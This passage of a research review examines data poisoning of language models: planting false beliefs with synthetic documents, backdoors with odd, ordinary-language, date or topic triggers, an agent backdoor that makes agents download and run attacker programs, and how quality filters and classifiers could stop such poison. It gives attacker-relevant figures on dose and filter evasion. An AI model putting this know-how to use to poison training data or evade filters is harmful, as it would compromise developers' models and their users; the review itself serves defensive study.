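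Repeating documents can partly replace adding new ones. With the total amount of training held constant, the researchers could repeat a much smaller set of documents several times without weakening the effect for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered the share of open-ended answers that supported it from 80 to 50 per cent. Deduplication would remove most of an attacker's copies, so the number of distinct documents is the more useful figure for poison on the web.

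Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct starting ideas they were drawn from. This made little difference to the results on direct questions about the claim, but questions about its consequences showed a far stronger effect when the documents were diverse. They think that diverse documents force the model to connect the claim with more of what it has already learned. A set of similar articles could therefore be enough to make a model repeat a claim without making it reason from the claim.

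Good writing mattered less than one might expect. The researchers started with a poor set of documents, which contained vague statements, contradictions and unfilled placeholders for names, and had a model revise one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with one another and clear about the claim improved the results substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous real ones, or removing them, made no difference, but putting technical language into lay terms weakened the effect on some tests.

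Wang and colleagues found much the same result by accident. They first reported that a round of revision greatly strengthened the planted beliefs, then found that a bug had left the original drafts inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, revision still helped, but less.

Good prose helps poisoned text pass a filter, but these findings indicate that it does little to make the text work in training. Some clumsy poison would presumably work too. A quality classifier that removes clumsy text may therefore be blocking poison that would have had an effect, which is a benefit even if the classifier never detects a false claim.

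A false claim's fit with the model's existing beliefs predicts the success of training better than any feature of the prose that the researchers tested. Before fine-tuning, they measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, that probability accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation on most measures of success after fine-tuning. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

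The false claims that a model learns most easily are therefore likely to be those that a language model grading web pages is least able to catch. An invented founding date for a small town contradicts almost nothing, so little would lead a grader to reject it or keep the model in training from learning it. The false account of the seasons would probably be harder to train into a model.

### Competing text and later training

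Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, when sources conflict, models tend to follow the more frequent claim or trust sources that look reliable. Their own test found little sign of the preference for reliable-looking sources. If frequency matters, true text should protect a model, especially on well-covered subjects. Alyukov and colleagues found the same pattern in search, where the Pravda network's pages surfaced mainly on topics that good sources had neglected.

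Fine-tuning removes much of that protection. The false documents come last, in a short run where they make up half of the text and the other half is ordinary web pages on other subjects. In pre-training, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, some of which contradict them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues placed their poison at random among ordinary pages, and even widely contradicted claims, such as a false height for Mont Blanc, had some effect. But the dose was high, and the models had trained on relatively little text. A direct test would hold the false text fixed and vary the amount of true text on the subject.

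Continual pre-training, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on newer text, falls between the two. *Layer of Truth* reports that minimal exposure to poisoned text flips factual beliefs in such models, and that standard governance practices do not prevent this. An update contains far less text than the original training run, so the same number of false documents would make up a larger share of it.

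The synthetic-document studies provide little evidence on whether a planted claim survives post-training, because they began with models that had already been through it and did no more training after planting the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the effect of the synthetic documents was as strong or stronger in larger models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models lost more of the planted preference, but they lost it during instruction tuning, a step that the other experiment did not include, so the two results may not conflict.

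There is some evidence that the text a model is trained on before post-training can affect the results of post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values their developer intended, after pre-training and before the fine-tuning that teaches those values. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This evidence is indirect because the documents made no false claims and the developer chose when the model would see them, which an outsider cannot do. Still, it would be unwise to assume that post-training erases everything a model learned before it.

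### Effect without passage through a filter

Like Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the medical and synthetic-document teams put their false text straight into the training data, so none of these experiments shows how much of it would have got there from the web. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes the closest thing to a filter, a step that discarded synthetic documents that were incoherent or off the subject. This step removes the worst of the text, as a quality classifier does, but its purpose was to make the training work.

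A real pipeline would probably keep some of the synthetic documents and remove others. An imitation textbook passage on Roman concrete has many of the qualities that earn a high score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, while an imitation news story about a golfer has few of them. If only the textbook passages got through, the surviving set would be less varied than the original. The results on variety suggest that the model might then still repeat the claim when asked about it directly but apply it less often elsewhere, so a filter could weaken the poison even if it didn't detect it.

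An attacker also needs enough documents to survive filtering. If 2,000 documents, the lower end of Slocum and colleagues' range, were enough in pre-training, and each had the same one-in-three chance of passing FineWeb's filters as an ordinary English page, the attacker would have to publish about 6,000. Adding the educational classifier, which passes about 7.5 per cent of typical pages, would raise that to about 80,000, though textbook-style pages would pass more often. Both numbers are far larger than the few hundred buying guides in the pump example, but a network that published 3.6 million articles in a year could easily reach them. Both estimates apply a count from fine-tuning to pre-training, where the poison competes with true text and the model trains on other text afterwards, so the real requirement could be much higher.

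Wang and colleagues have released their code, so researchers could add the missing filtering step with little extra work. They could run the synthetic documents for each claim through a published filtering pipeline and record how many pass. They could then train one model on the documents that pass and another on an equal number drawn at random from the full set. Comparing the two models' answers would show whether the documents that pass are any less effective.

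## Backdoors triggered by ordinary language

Unlike a planted false claim, a backdoor requires the poisoned documents to teach both a trigger and the behaviour that follows it, and a filter could flag either one. In the best-known experiments both are easy to spot, because the trigger is an odd string and the behaviour is gibberish. Newer experiments use triggers that occur in normal writing, and a few have changed models with text in which no sentence is false or harmful.

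### Odd strings and gibberish

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, counting repeats, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers do. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed string.

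Each backdoor's score was the increase in the perplexity of the model's output when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

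Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if three Latin-sounding words followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the Llama backdoor.

It is less clear whether such backdoors last. Further training on clean text slowly eroded the language switch, and according to an appendix, the pre-training backdoors did not survive post-training. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested realistic safety training. The gibberish backdoor planted by Zhang, Rando and colleagues survived post-training, at a dose only two or three times as large. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

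Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so the study doesn't show how many would have passed a filter. Probably few would, because most of each document is random tokens. If a filter rejected 99 in 100, an attacker would have to publish about 25,000 documents to get 250 through. Anthropic makes a related point, that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, not by how many documents they can write.

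In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters give a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither appears in the training set, so a search of the data would not find them. A program computed the poisoned text so that training on it would change the model in much the same way as training on the secret prompt and response. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data.

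Less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, and benchmark scores did not fall. The largest model matched the secret responses so closely that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

But the computed text is incoherent, and NVIDIA's quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their poison is easy to filter out and say a perplexity filter would also catch it. The average perplexity they report, 8.6, would be low even for ordinary prose, so it is presumably a logarithm. A quality filter is a real defence against poison like this, even though the trigger and response are hidden.

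### Phrases, topics and dates as triggers

In 2021, Eric Wallace and others added 50 examples to the training data of a sentiment classifier, which then tended to rate texts mentioning James Bond as positive. According to Souly and colleagues, Alexander Wan and others showed in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples in instruction tuning could make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Souly and colleagues also list studies in which the trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style or punctuation. They note that such a trigger could single out users from one social group if its members phrase their requests alike.

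A date can also be a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But the researchers planted them by fine-tuning already trained models, so their persistence is weak evidence about whether a backdoor learned from web text would also persist.

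A topic trigger doesn't require any particular word to appear. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection as the state of the art for such triggers. The attacker poisons instruction-tuning data so that the model answers any request on a chosen topic in a certain way. The pump maker's false belief could become a backdoor this way if, for example, the model praised the brand only in conversations about allotments.

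*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that any single word, common or rare, can be the trigger. The planted answers contain only the word "Sure", so a filter that checks answers for harmful content would not flag them. Some of the fine-tuned models nevertheless gave harmful answers to dangerous requests that contained the trigger, but not to those without it.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested how closely a user's wording has to match an ordinary-language trigger. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model so that this happened only with the phrase "looks like a duck". Its answers were misaligned 17.5 per cent of the time with the phrase and less than 0.2 per cent of the time without any trigger.

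Other wordings also triggered the backdoor. "Walks like a duck" gave 17.5 per cent and "quacks like a duck" 23.8 per cent, more than the phrase from training. The model had evidently learned something about the phrase's meaning and not just its letters. Odd strings tend to be more exact triggers, and the fine-tuned Llama models in the 250-document study mostly ignored strings that resembled the trigger.

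A backdoor triggered by ordinary language might survive rewriting that destroys an odd string, since a paraphrase usually keeps the meaning. But if it responds to a whole family of phrases, testers have more ways to find it by chance, and ordinary users may set it off by accident. In the invented example of the spring fair, a customer who asked about banks and mentioned some other local festival might also get the planted recommendation.

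### An ordinary trigger planted in pre-training

The ordinary-language triggers described so far were all planted either through fine-tuning or in small classifiers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put one into pre-training data and followed it through every later stage of training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, and then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All the post-training data was clean.

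The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. In one version, the trigger was a string of rare symbols. In the other, it was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear in normal work on that company's machines. The table covers agents poisoned with ordinary prose. It gives the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which an agent, after all post-training, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

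| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more effective than its success rate per try would. The 92.7 per cent figure implies an average success rate of at least about 8 per cent per try, and the 10.5 per cent figure implies at least about 0.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues justify the measure on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

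Post-training barely affected the file-path backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after training on preferred answers, and 92.7 per cent after a final stage that rewarded the agent for completing tasks. The backdoor was hardly detectable before instruction tuning because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed it.

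Other tests would have missed it too. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of harmless command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries on the same tasks with the rare string removed. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poison.

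The gap between the two triggers doesn't prove that models learn ordinary triggers more easily, because the file path was part of the user's own request, whereas the rare string sat beside an unrelated task, where a model has less reason to act on it. That difference still matters to an attacker, because the victim supplies the file path, but someone has to place a rare string where the agent will read it.

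Hu and colleagues also compared prose with poison laid out as transcripts of an agent at work, which a filter could find with a simple search for chat labels. With the file-path trigger, the transcripts succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time in the largest model, against 92.7 per cent for prose. With the rare string, the transcripts never succeeded. The text that was harder to detect was also far more effective in this experiment, which is the best evidence so far that some working poison is already well written.

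Hu and colleagues mixed the poison into FineWeb after filtering, so their experiment did not test whether it would pass a filter. They argue that data filters would have trouble detecting prose that contains no rare string or chat labels. That is plausible for filters that look for anomalies, but the poison is technical writing, and FineWeb's rules discarded nearly all the genuine technical documentation in the Poison Fountain study. The poisoned documents might contain fewer symbols than a software manual and so pass more often. But they all contain the same malicious command with the same web address, so a check for unknown addresses that recur across many sites might catch them regardless of style.

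The dose was also large, at 0.1 per cent or roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses only with the rare string, in single training runs. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent at the full dose in the same series and none without the trigger. A dose twenty times as large as the smallest gave 0.8 per cent, so figures this low are mostly noise. We don't know how few documents a file-path trigger would need, and the figure of 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor is a poor guide to more complicated behaviour.

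The *Gaperon* models contain a harmless backdoor that their developers planted during a full pre-training run. They placed triggers in otherwise natural English text, followed each with a continuation in another language, and showed the model each poisoned sample only once. Because the developers know what they planted, other researchers can use the models to check whether a detection method finds it.

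### Harmless text that changes a model

Hu and colleagues' documents contained a malicious command, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Alex Cloud and others in 2025. A model told to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open models.

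According to the newer paper's title, the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If so, the effect should not appear in ordinary pre-training, which adjusts all the weights. Even if it did, the number sequences would be poor web poison because FineWeb's rule against pages of symbols and numbers would discard them.

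Subliminal learning also seems to need two closely related models, since it nearly vanished when a Qwen model trained on GPT-4o's output. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to readable text and found that it worked between different model families. They had a model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday requests. They then discarded every answer in which a keyword search or a language-model judge detected a hint of the target of that preference. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, such as "Charlotte Bronte" in response to a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre*.

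Models fine-tuned on these answers still took on the preference. For each of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom), the researchers asked models in 50 ways to name their favourite thing of some kind. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never named the target. The next table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after three treatments of the poisoned data.

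| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | After a fully briefed judge filtered the data | After another model paraphrased every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge was given the target, the attack method and the name of the model that wrote the data, information no real defender would have. It still flagged only 1 to 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, about the same share as such judges wrongly flag in clean data. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison stopped only the Stalin attack. In total, Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack.

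Paraphrasing, one of the two strongest defences, had a substantial effect, though they call the reductions from both marginal. Averaged over the four targets, it cut the preference from 60 to 33 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini and from 57 to 39 per cent in the larger GPT-4.1. That isn't enough to make a dataset safe, but it suggests that some of the signal lies in the choice of words and the rest in something a paraphrase keeps.

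It is unclear what that something is. Open-ended requests carried the preference much better than requests with one right answer, perhaps because they give the writer more freedom to express it. But when Draganov and colleagues steered a model's internal activations towards a target, the model produced data that expressed the preference openly, and models trained on that data mostly acquired less of it. The researchers say they find this confusing.

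The method can also plant a backdoor. When half of the training examples paired a faintly pro-Reagan request with a faintly pro-Catholic answer, the models favoured Catholicism more if a user mentioned Reagan. Mentions of the United States had a weaker effect. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism triggering a preference for Reagan, worked much less well. Auditors who directly questioned the models flagged every model that had a constant preference, but also 30 per cent of clean ones. They did substantially worse on the backdoored models.

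In a related line of work, the poison is easier to see once someone knows what to look for. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and others showed that a model can infer a pattern from harmless examples and act on it in contexts far from those examples. In an inductive backdoor, the model works out the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, without having seen them together in training. Draganov and colleagues summarise another of the paper's experiments, in which training on facts about Hitler gave a model a Hitler persona.

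They also tested their defences on two of Betley's datasets, the Hitler set and a set about Israeli dishes. A judge briefed on the attack caught every example in both. A check for unusual word frequencies caught all of the Hitler set and none of the dishes set. So text that is harmless sentence by sentence can still be detected as a collection, at least by a defender who already knows the target.

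### What a perfect fact-checker would let through

A filter that recognised every false statement would stop the pump maker's false durability figures and the false account of the seasons, but it would do little against most of the text described here. Number sequences contain no claims, and a one-word reply of "Sure" is neither true nor false. The Phantom Transfer data includes true statements, such as that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Jane Eyre* and that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Facts about a dictator's life can also all be accurate.

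The effect of such text comes from which true or neutral sentences appear and how often they appear together. The invented fair could work the same way if the bank really had sponsored a spring fair for years. An attacker could publish many accurate articles about the sponsorship, and a model might learn to bring up the bank whenever a customer mentioned the fair. A fact-checker or human editor reading the articles one at a time would rightly approve each of them.

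The technical documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment are harder to catch. They give invented descriptions of how certain machines are supposed to behave, but only someone with access to the company's internal documentation could tell. A filter that rejected every statement it could not confirm would also discard a great deal of honest technical writing. Filters that score a document's form do no better on published attacks. Those that Zhang and colleagues tested kept poisoned documents and their clean counterparts at similar rates.

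### Dose and the open web

Nearly all the language-model results in this area come from fine-tuning. The exceptions are the experiments by Hu et al., Souly et al. and Bouaziz et al., and the deliberate backdoor in Gaperon. Fine-tuning makes poisoning easier here, as it did in the synthetic-document studies. This is especially true of Phantom Transfer, whose datasets were entirely poisoned unless the researchers diluted them on purpose. When they did, success depended on the share of poisoned examples. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000.

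That is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for odd strings, and the difference in triggers may explain it. Clean text never contains the odd string, so it doesn't train the model to ignore it. Other text about religion does counteract a general preference for Catholicism, and adding clean text adds more of it. A backdoor with an ordinary trigger would presumably fall in between, depending on how often the trigger appears in clean text without the planted behaviour.

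If 40 per cent of the text had to be poisoned, as in the mixtures above, an attacker would need more than two trillion tokens in a training set the size of Olmo 3's, which no web campaign could supply. A smaller share might still have some effect, but Draganov and colleagues did not test pre-training. They set out to study the more realistic case of a developer who fine-tunes a model on an instruction dataset that somebody else has published.

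*Winter Soldier* is still the closest example of this kind of attack in pre-training, though its poisoned documents are unreadable. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such poison harder to spot, but they have not shown that poison written as ordinary prose would still work.

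## What a classifier that cannot be fooled would change

A quality classifier that could not be fooled would give a page the same score whatever superficial changes its writer made. It would still pass any poisoned text good enough to score well without them. How much poison it would stop depends on how much the text alone can reveal about a page's truth and purpose, and on how much superficial changes help attackers.

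### What the text can reveal

A classifier that sees only the text must give identical pages identical scores, whether or not they are true and whatever the writer intended. The sentence "this pump lasts twice as long as any rival" reads the same whether or not the maker's tests support it. A retired teacher who misremembers the year a town was founded and a propagandist who invents one can write the same paragraph.

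*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes a similar argument about images. Without strong assumptions about the data, a defender cannot tell a backdoor's trigger from features already in the data. An attacker may not even need to alter the dataset, since a tennis ball already works as a trigger in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The counterpart in text would be accurate articles about a bank that really sponsors a spring fair.

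A classifier can still use some knowledge of the world to judge a page, and a large language model has a great deal of it. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested how well a model can find factual errors with that knowledge alone. Working at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, they sorted 234 published corrections by type and planted similar errors, such as a wrong name, date or unit, in other articles. They then asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. It found 39 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of the words it marked were wrong, for an F1 score of 52 per cent. On 147 real errors from the corrections, F1 fell to 17 per cent.

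GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text contradicted the error. It also did fairly well on errors of scale, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. It did much worse on errors that only outside knowledge could expose, and these made up most of the test. The test covered only Japanese news, and newer models may do better. But the test was easier than filtering the web in one respect, because 1,100 of its 1,200 cases had an altered word. Errors are rarer on ordinary pages, so a larger share of the passages the model flagged there would be correct.

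Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing their human annotators with language models when checking Poison Fountain's output for defects. They gave six models the same four criteria the annotators used. The models' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Style is not much help either. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, point out that people write differently when they lie, whereas a language model's style is the same for true and false text. They made *New York Times* articles false by adding and deleting words such as "not", and trained a detector on samples of these. It was 53 per cent accurate on articles with two changes, close to guessing, and 65 per cent accurate on articles with six or ten. In another test,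 the detector easily spotted a single machine-written sentence in a human article, but was only 71 per cent accurate at judging whether such sentences were true. Human readers were fooled too, though outside sources helped them. A newer detector would have no more stylistic evidence to work with when a false article differs from a true one by two words.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows, in a formal model, that a detector trained only on true statements typically cannot learn to recognise false ones. Adding false statements labelled as false makes the problem solvable in principle, though the number of labels and the amount of computation needed are open questions. DataComp-LM's classifier had no labels for truth. Gaperon's classifier comes closest to having them, because factual reliability was among the criteria for its grades,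 but those grades came from a language model with the same limits as the models in the Nikkei and Poison Fountain tests.

### Stability and the single changed fact

The usual way to make a classifier hard to fool is to make it stable, so that small changes to a text cause only small changes in its score. This works against detecting a false fact. Write *s*(*x*) for the score of page *x*, and suppose that replacing one word never moves the score by more than *ε*. Take an accurate paragraph on the seasons, which says that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, and a copy that says July. Then

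|*s*(true) − *s*(false)| ≤ *ε*.

If the filter keeps pages that score at least *c*, it can keep the true paragraph and reject the false one only when the true one scores between *c* and *c* + *ε*. Making the classifier more stable shrinks *ε*, which narrows that range.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and classifiers trained to ignore small changes still labelled it a 3. They also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87 per cent accuracy on images altered within a set limit. They altered images within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier gave the same answer as people on 60 per cent of the images altered automatically and 12 per cent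 of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held because it covered only whether the classifier kept its original answer, even when the alteration had made that answer wrong.

A better classifier would ignore rewordings that keep the meaning and react to those that change it. This requires a measure of distance that puts every rewording of a true page closer to that page than any false version. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new item correctly by finding the nearest item with a known label. A classifier that is perfectly stable under rewording and perfectly sensitive to changed facts would therefore be a perfect fact-checker.

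An imperfect version of such a classifier is easier to build. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) worked with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer although the meaning has stayed the same, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its answer although the meaning has changed.

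| Model | Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| BERT | For stability under synonyms | 11% | 63% |
| BERT | Balanced | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | For stability under synonyms | 10% | 67% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 28% | 33% |

Training for stability alone made the models worse at noticing changed meanings. Balanced training, which uses both kinds of altered sentence, beat ordinary training on both attacks, so the trade-off is less strict in practice than the image results might suggest. However, it lost more than half of the protection against synonyms that stability training had gained.

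The balanced method would be hard to apply to judging whether statements are true. In the sentence-pair task, a reader can tell from the text alone that one sentence no longer follows from the other. A web page that says the Earth is closest to the Sun in July has no second sentence to contradict it. Balanced training could teach a classifier to score the July and January versions differently, but someone would have to label the correct version of this fact and every other.

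Stability can still serve its original purpose. If a filter is meant to measure how well a page teaches, a page with a wrong month may deserve nearly the same score as an equally clear page with the right one.

### The most that evasion can add

The gain from evasion has a simple upper limit. Suppose an attacker tries to place poison on *N* pages, a share *r* gets through every other step of the pipeline, and the quality filter keeps a share *q* of the unaltered poison that reaches it. Then *Nrq* documents end up in the training data. A perfect disguise would raise *q* to 1 and leave *Nr* documents, so evasion multiplies the survivors by at most

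*Nr* / *Nrq* = 1/*q*.

A classifier that no disguise could fool can therefore cut the survivors by at most the same factor.

The planted comments that Graf and colleagues followed through the Olmo 3 pipeline supply numbers for this. An attacker who wants *n* documents in the data must try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability, the product of their five rates:

*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.00134.

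For 250 documents, that means about 187,000 pages. If the quality filter kept everything, the last factor would be 1, *p* would be about 0.00284, and the attacker would need about 88,000 pages. Perfect evasion would therefore cut the number of pages needed by a factor of 2.1. An attacker who tried only pages known to accept comments would need about 6,300 of them without evasion and 3,000 with it, also a factor of 2.1.

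The next table holds the other four rates fixed and varies the share the quality filter keeps. With perfect evasion, 88,000 pages are needed in every row.

| Share kept without evasion | Where the share comes from | Pages needed for 250 documents | Most that evasion can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.1% | Pages with planted comments, Olmo 3 filter | 187,000 | 2.1 times |
| 42.6% | Poison Fountain's text, DataComp-LM classifier alone | 206,000 | 2.3 times |
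| 7.5% | Typical web pages, FineWeb-Edu classifier, cut-off of 3 | 1.2 million | 13 times |
| 2% | Roughly the share of web pages that Llama graded 4 or 5 | 4.4 million | 50 times |

The lower rows use pass rates for ordinary pages, because nobody has measured how often fluent poison that is known to work in pre-training gets through. Well-written poison on a school subject would presumably pass the FineWeb-Edu classifier much more often than 7.5 per cent of the time, so an attacker would gain less by evading it.

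Real disguises also fall short of the limit. The Wikipedia-style rewriting that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested would raise the FineWeb-Edu classifier's intake by a factor of about 1.8, compared with a limit of 13. Repeatedly revising planted comments produced no significant gain.

An attacker can also make up for a low *q* by posting more. With automated commenting software, a factor of 2.1 means running it about twice as long. Graf and colleagues think such software could post the volume needed for 250 documents. Other kinds of poison may need many more documents, but the factor is the same however many are needed.

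The limit assumes that each surviving document is counted once. In the final Olmo 3 mix, the best-scoring pages appear up to seven times. If a disguise lifted a page from a tier with one copy to a tier with seven, the gain could reach 7/0.471, or about 15. A comment can hardly raise a page that far, because the article above it determines most of the score, but an attacker who writes the whole page might. It is uncertain how much the extra copies would help the attacker, because repeated documents only partly replaced new ones in the fine-tuning experiments.

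### When resistance to evasion matters more

The limit of 1/*q* is reassuring only when *q* is large. For poison that needs artificial strings, *q* can be close to zero. NVIDIA's classifier rated every poisoned document in *Winter Soldier* as low quality, so an attacker would depend almost entirely on disguise. Paraphrasing is an obvious disguise, but it left only about 1 per cent of such poison intact in Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, so it would help only if the filter already rejected about 99 documents in 100. A more careful disguise might keep the string intact, and a classifier that still caught the poison would be a real defence.

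Strict cut-offs also lower *q*. At a cut-off of 4, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that restyling got about 1 per cent of pages past the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Llama graded 2 per cent of pages 4 or 5. If the classifier passes about the same share of unaltered pages, restyling would increase the number of pages that pass by half. Evasion therefore matters more to a developer who wants a small, highly selected dataset than to one who, like the Olmo team, uses low thresholds and keeps a much larger share of the pages that reach the filter.

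An attacker who controls few pages cannot make up for filtering by posting more. Suppose 300 of the pump maker's buying guides reach the quality filter. If it keeps 47.1 per cent, 141 survive, whereas all 300 would survive with a perfect disguise. In the experiment on gibberish backdoors, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. If buying guides behaved like that backdoor, doubling the number that survive could decide whether an attack this close to the threshold succeeds. If the filter kept only 2 per cent, six guides would survive, and the attack would almost certainly depend on evasion.

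Some poison scores badly because of its format or genre, so rewriting it as another kind of page could greatly improve its chances of being kept. FineWeb kept 1.6 per cent of the imitation documentation from Poison Fountain but, by a rough estimate, about 65 per cent of Poison Fountain's other text. A classifier that is harder to fool would not reduce that gap, because a simple rule about words and symbols causes most of it. Changes to subject matter are a harder problem, because they can make a page more educational. If the pump maker recast its guide as a clear lesson on how pumps work, with the false claim in the middle, the page would gain some of the educational value that the classifier measures, so even a classifier that nobody could fool might be right to raise its score.

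Robustness would matter most in a filter that also checked whether text was true. Such a filter would reject false poison as first written, so *q* would be small, and the attacker's success would depend on getting the filter to accept false claims. Developers who add truth checks to their pipelines will therefore need them to withstand deliberate attack. Quality filters need this robustness less because well-written poison already passes them.

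Some theory also favours good filters. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a formal model in which an attacker adds mislabelled examples carrying a hidden mark to a classifier's training data. Under certain assumptions, removing the marked examples and learning a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems. But the filter in this result identifies poisoned examples. A quality classifier that passes poisoned and clean documents at similar rates does not, and making it harder to fool would not change that.

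More robust classifiers would still be useful against poisoning. Crude documents can apparently work in training, so a classifier that couldn't be fooled by easy restyling would force attackers to write better documents or post more of them. Language models have made better writing easy to produce, so this would probably deter careless attackers more than well-funded ones. The classifier would also keep out poor pages restyled by people who aren't trying to poison anything, such as marketers trying to look authoritative, and these people may well outnumber the poisoners.

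## Checks on truth, source and effect

### A score for accuracy

Most quality classifiers give a page one overall score. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, gave factual accuracy a score of its own, alongside scores for engagement, teaching structure and the age of learner a page suits. They showed GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, pairs of excerpts from an educational dataset and asked which one better met the definition of accuracy. They then trained a model of about 4 billion parameters to give each text a score *s*, so that the chance of the larger model preferring text *j* to text *i* is

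1 / (1 + e^(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

Two texts with equal scores each have an even chance of winning the comparison, and a text that scores two points higher than the other has an 88 per cent chance. The trained scorer rates one page at a time, so it can process a whole dataset without using GPT-4.1-mini again.

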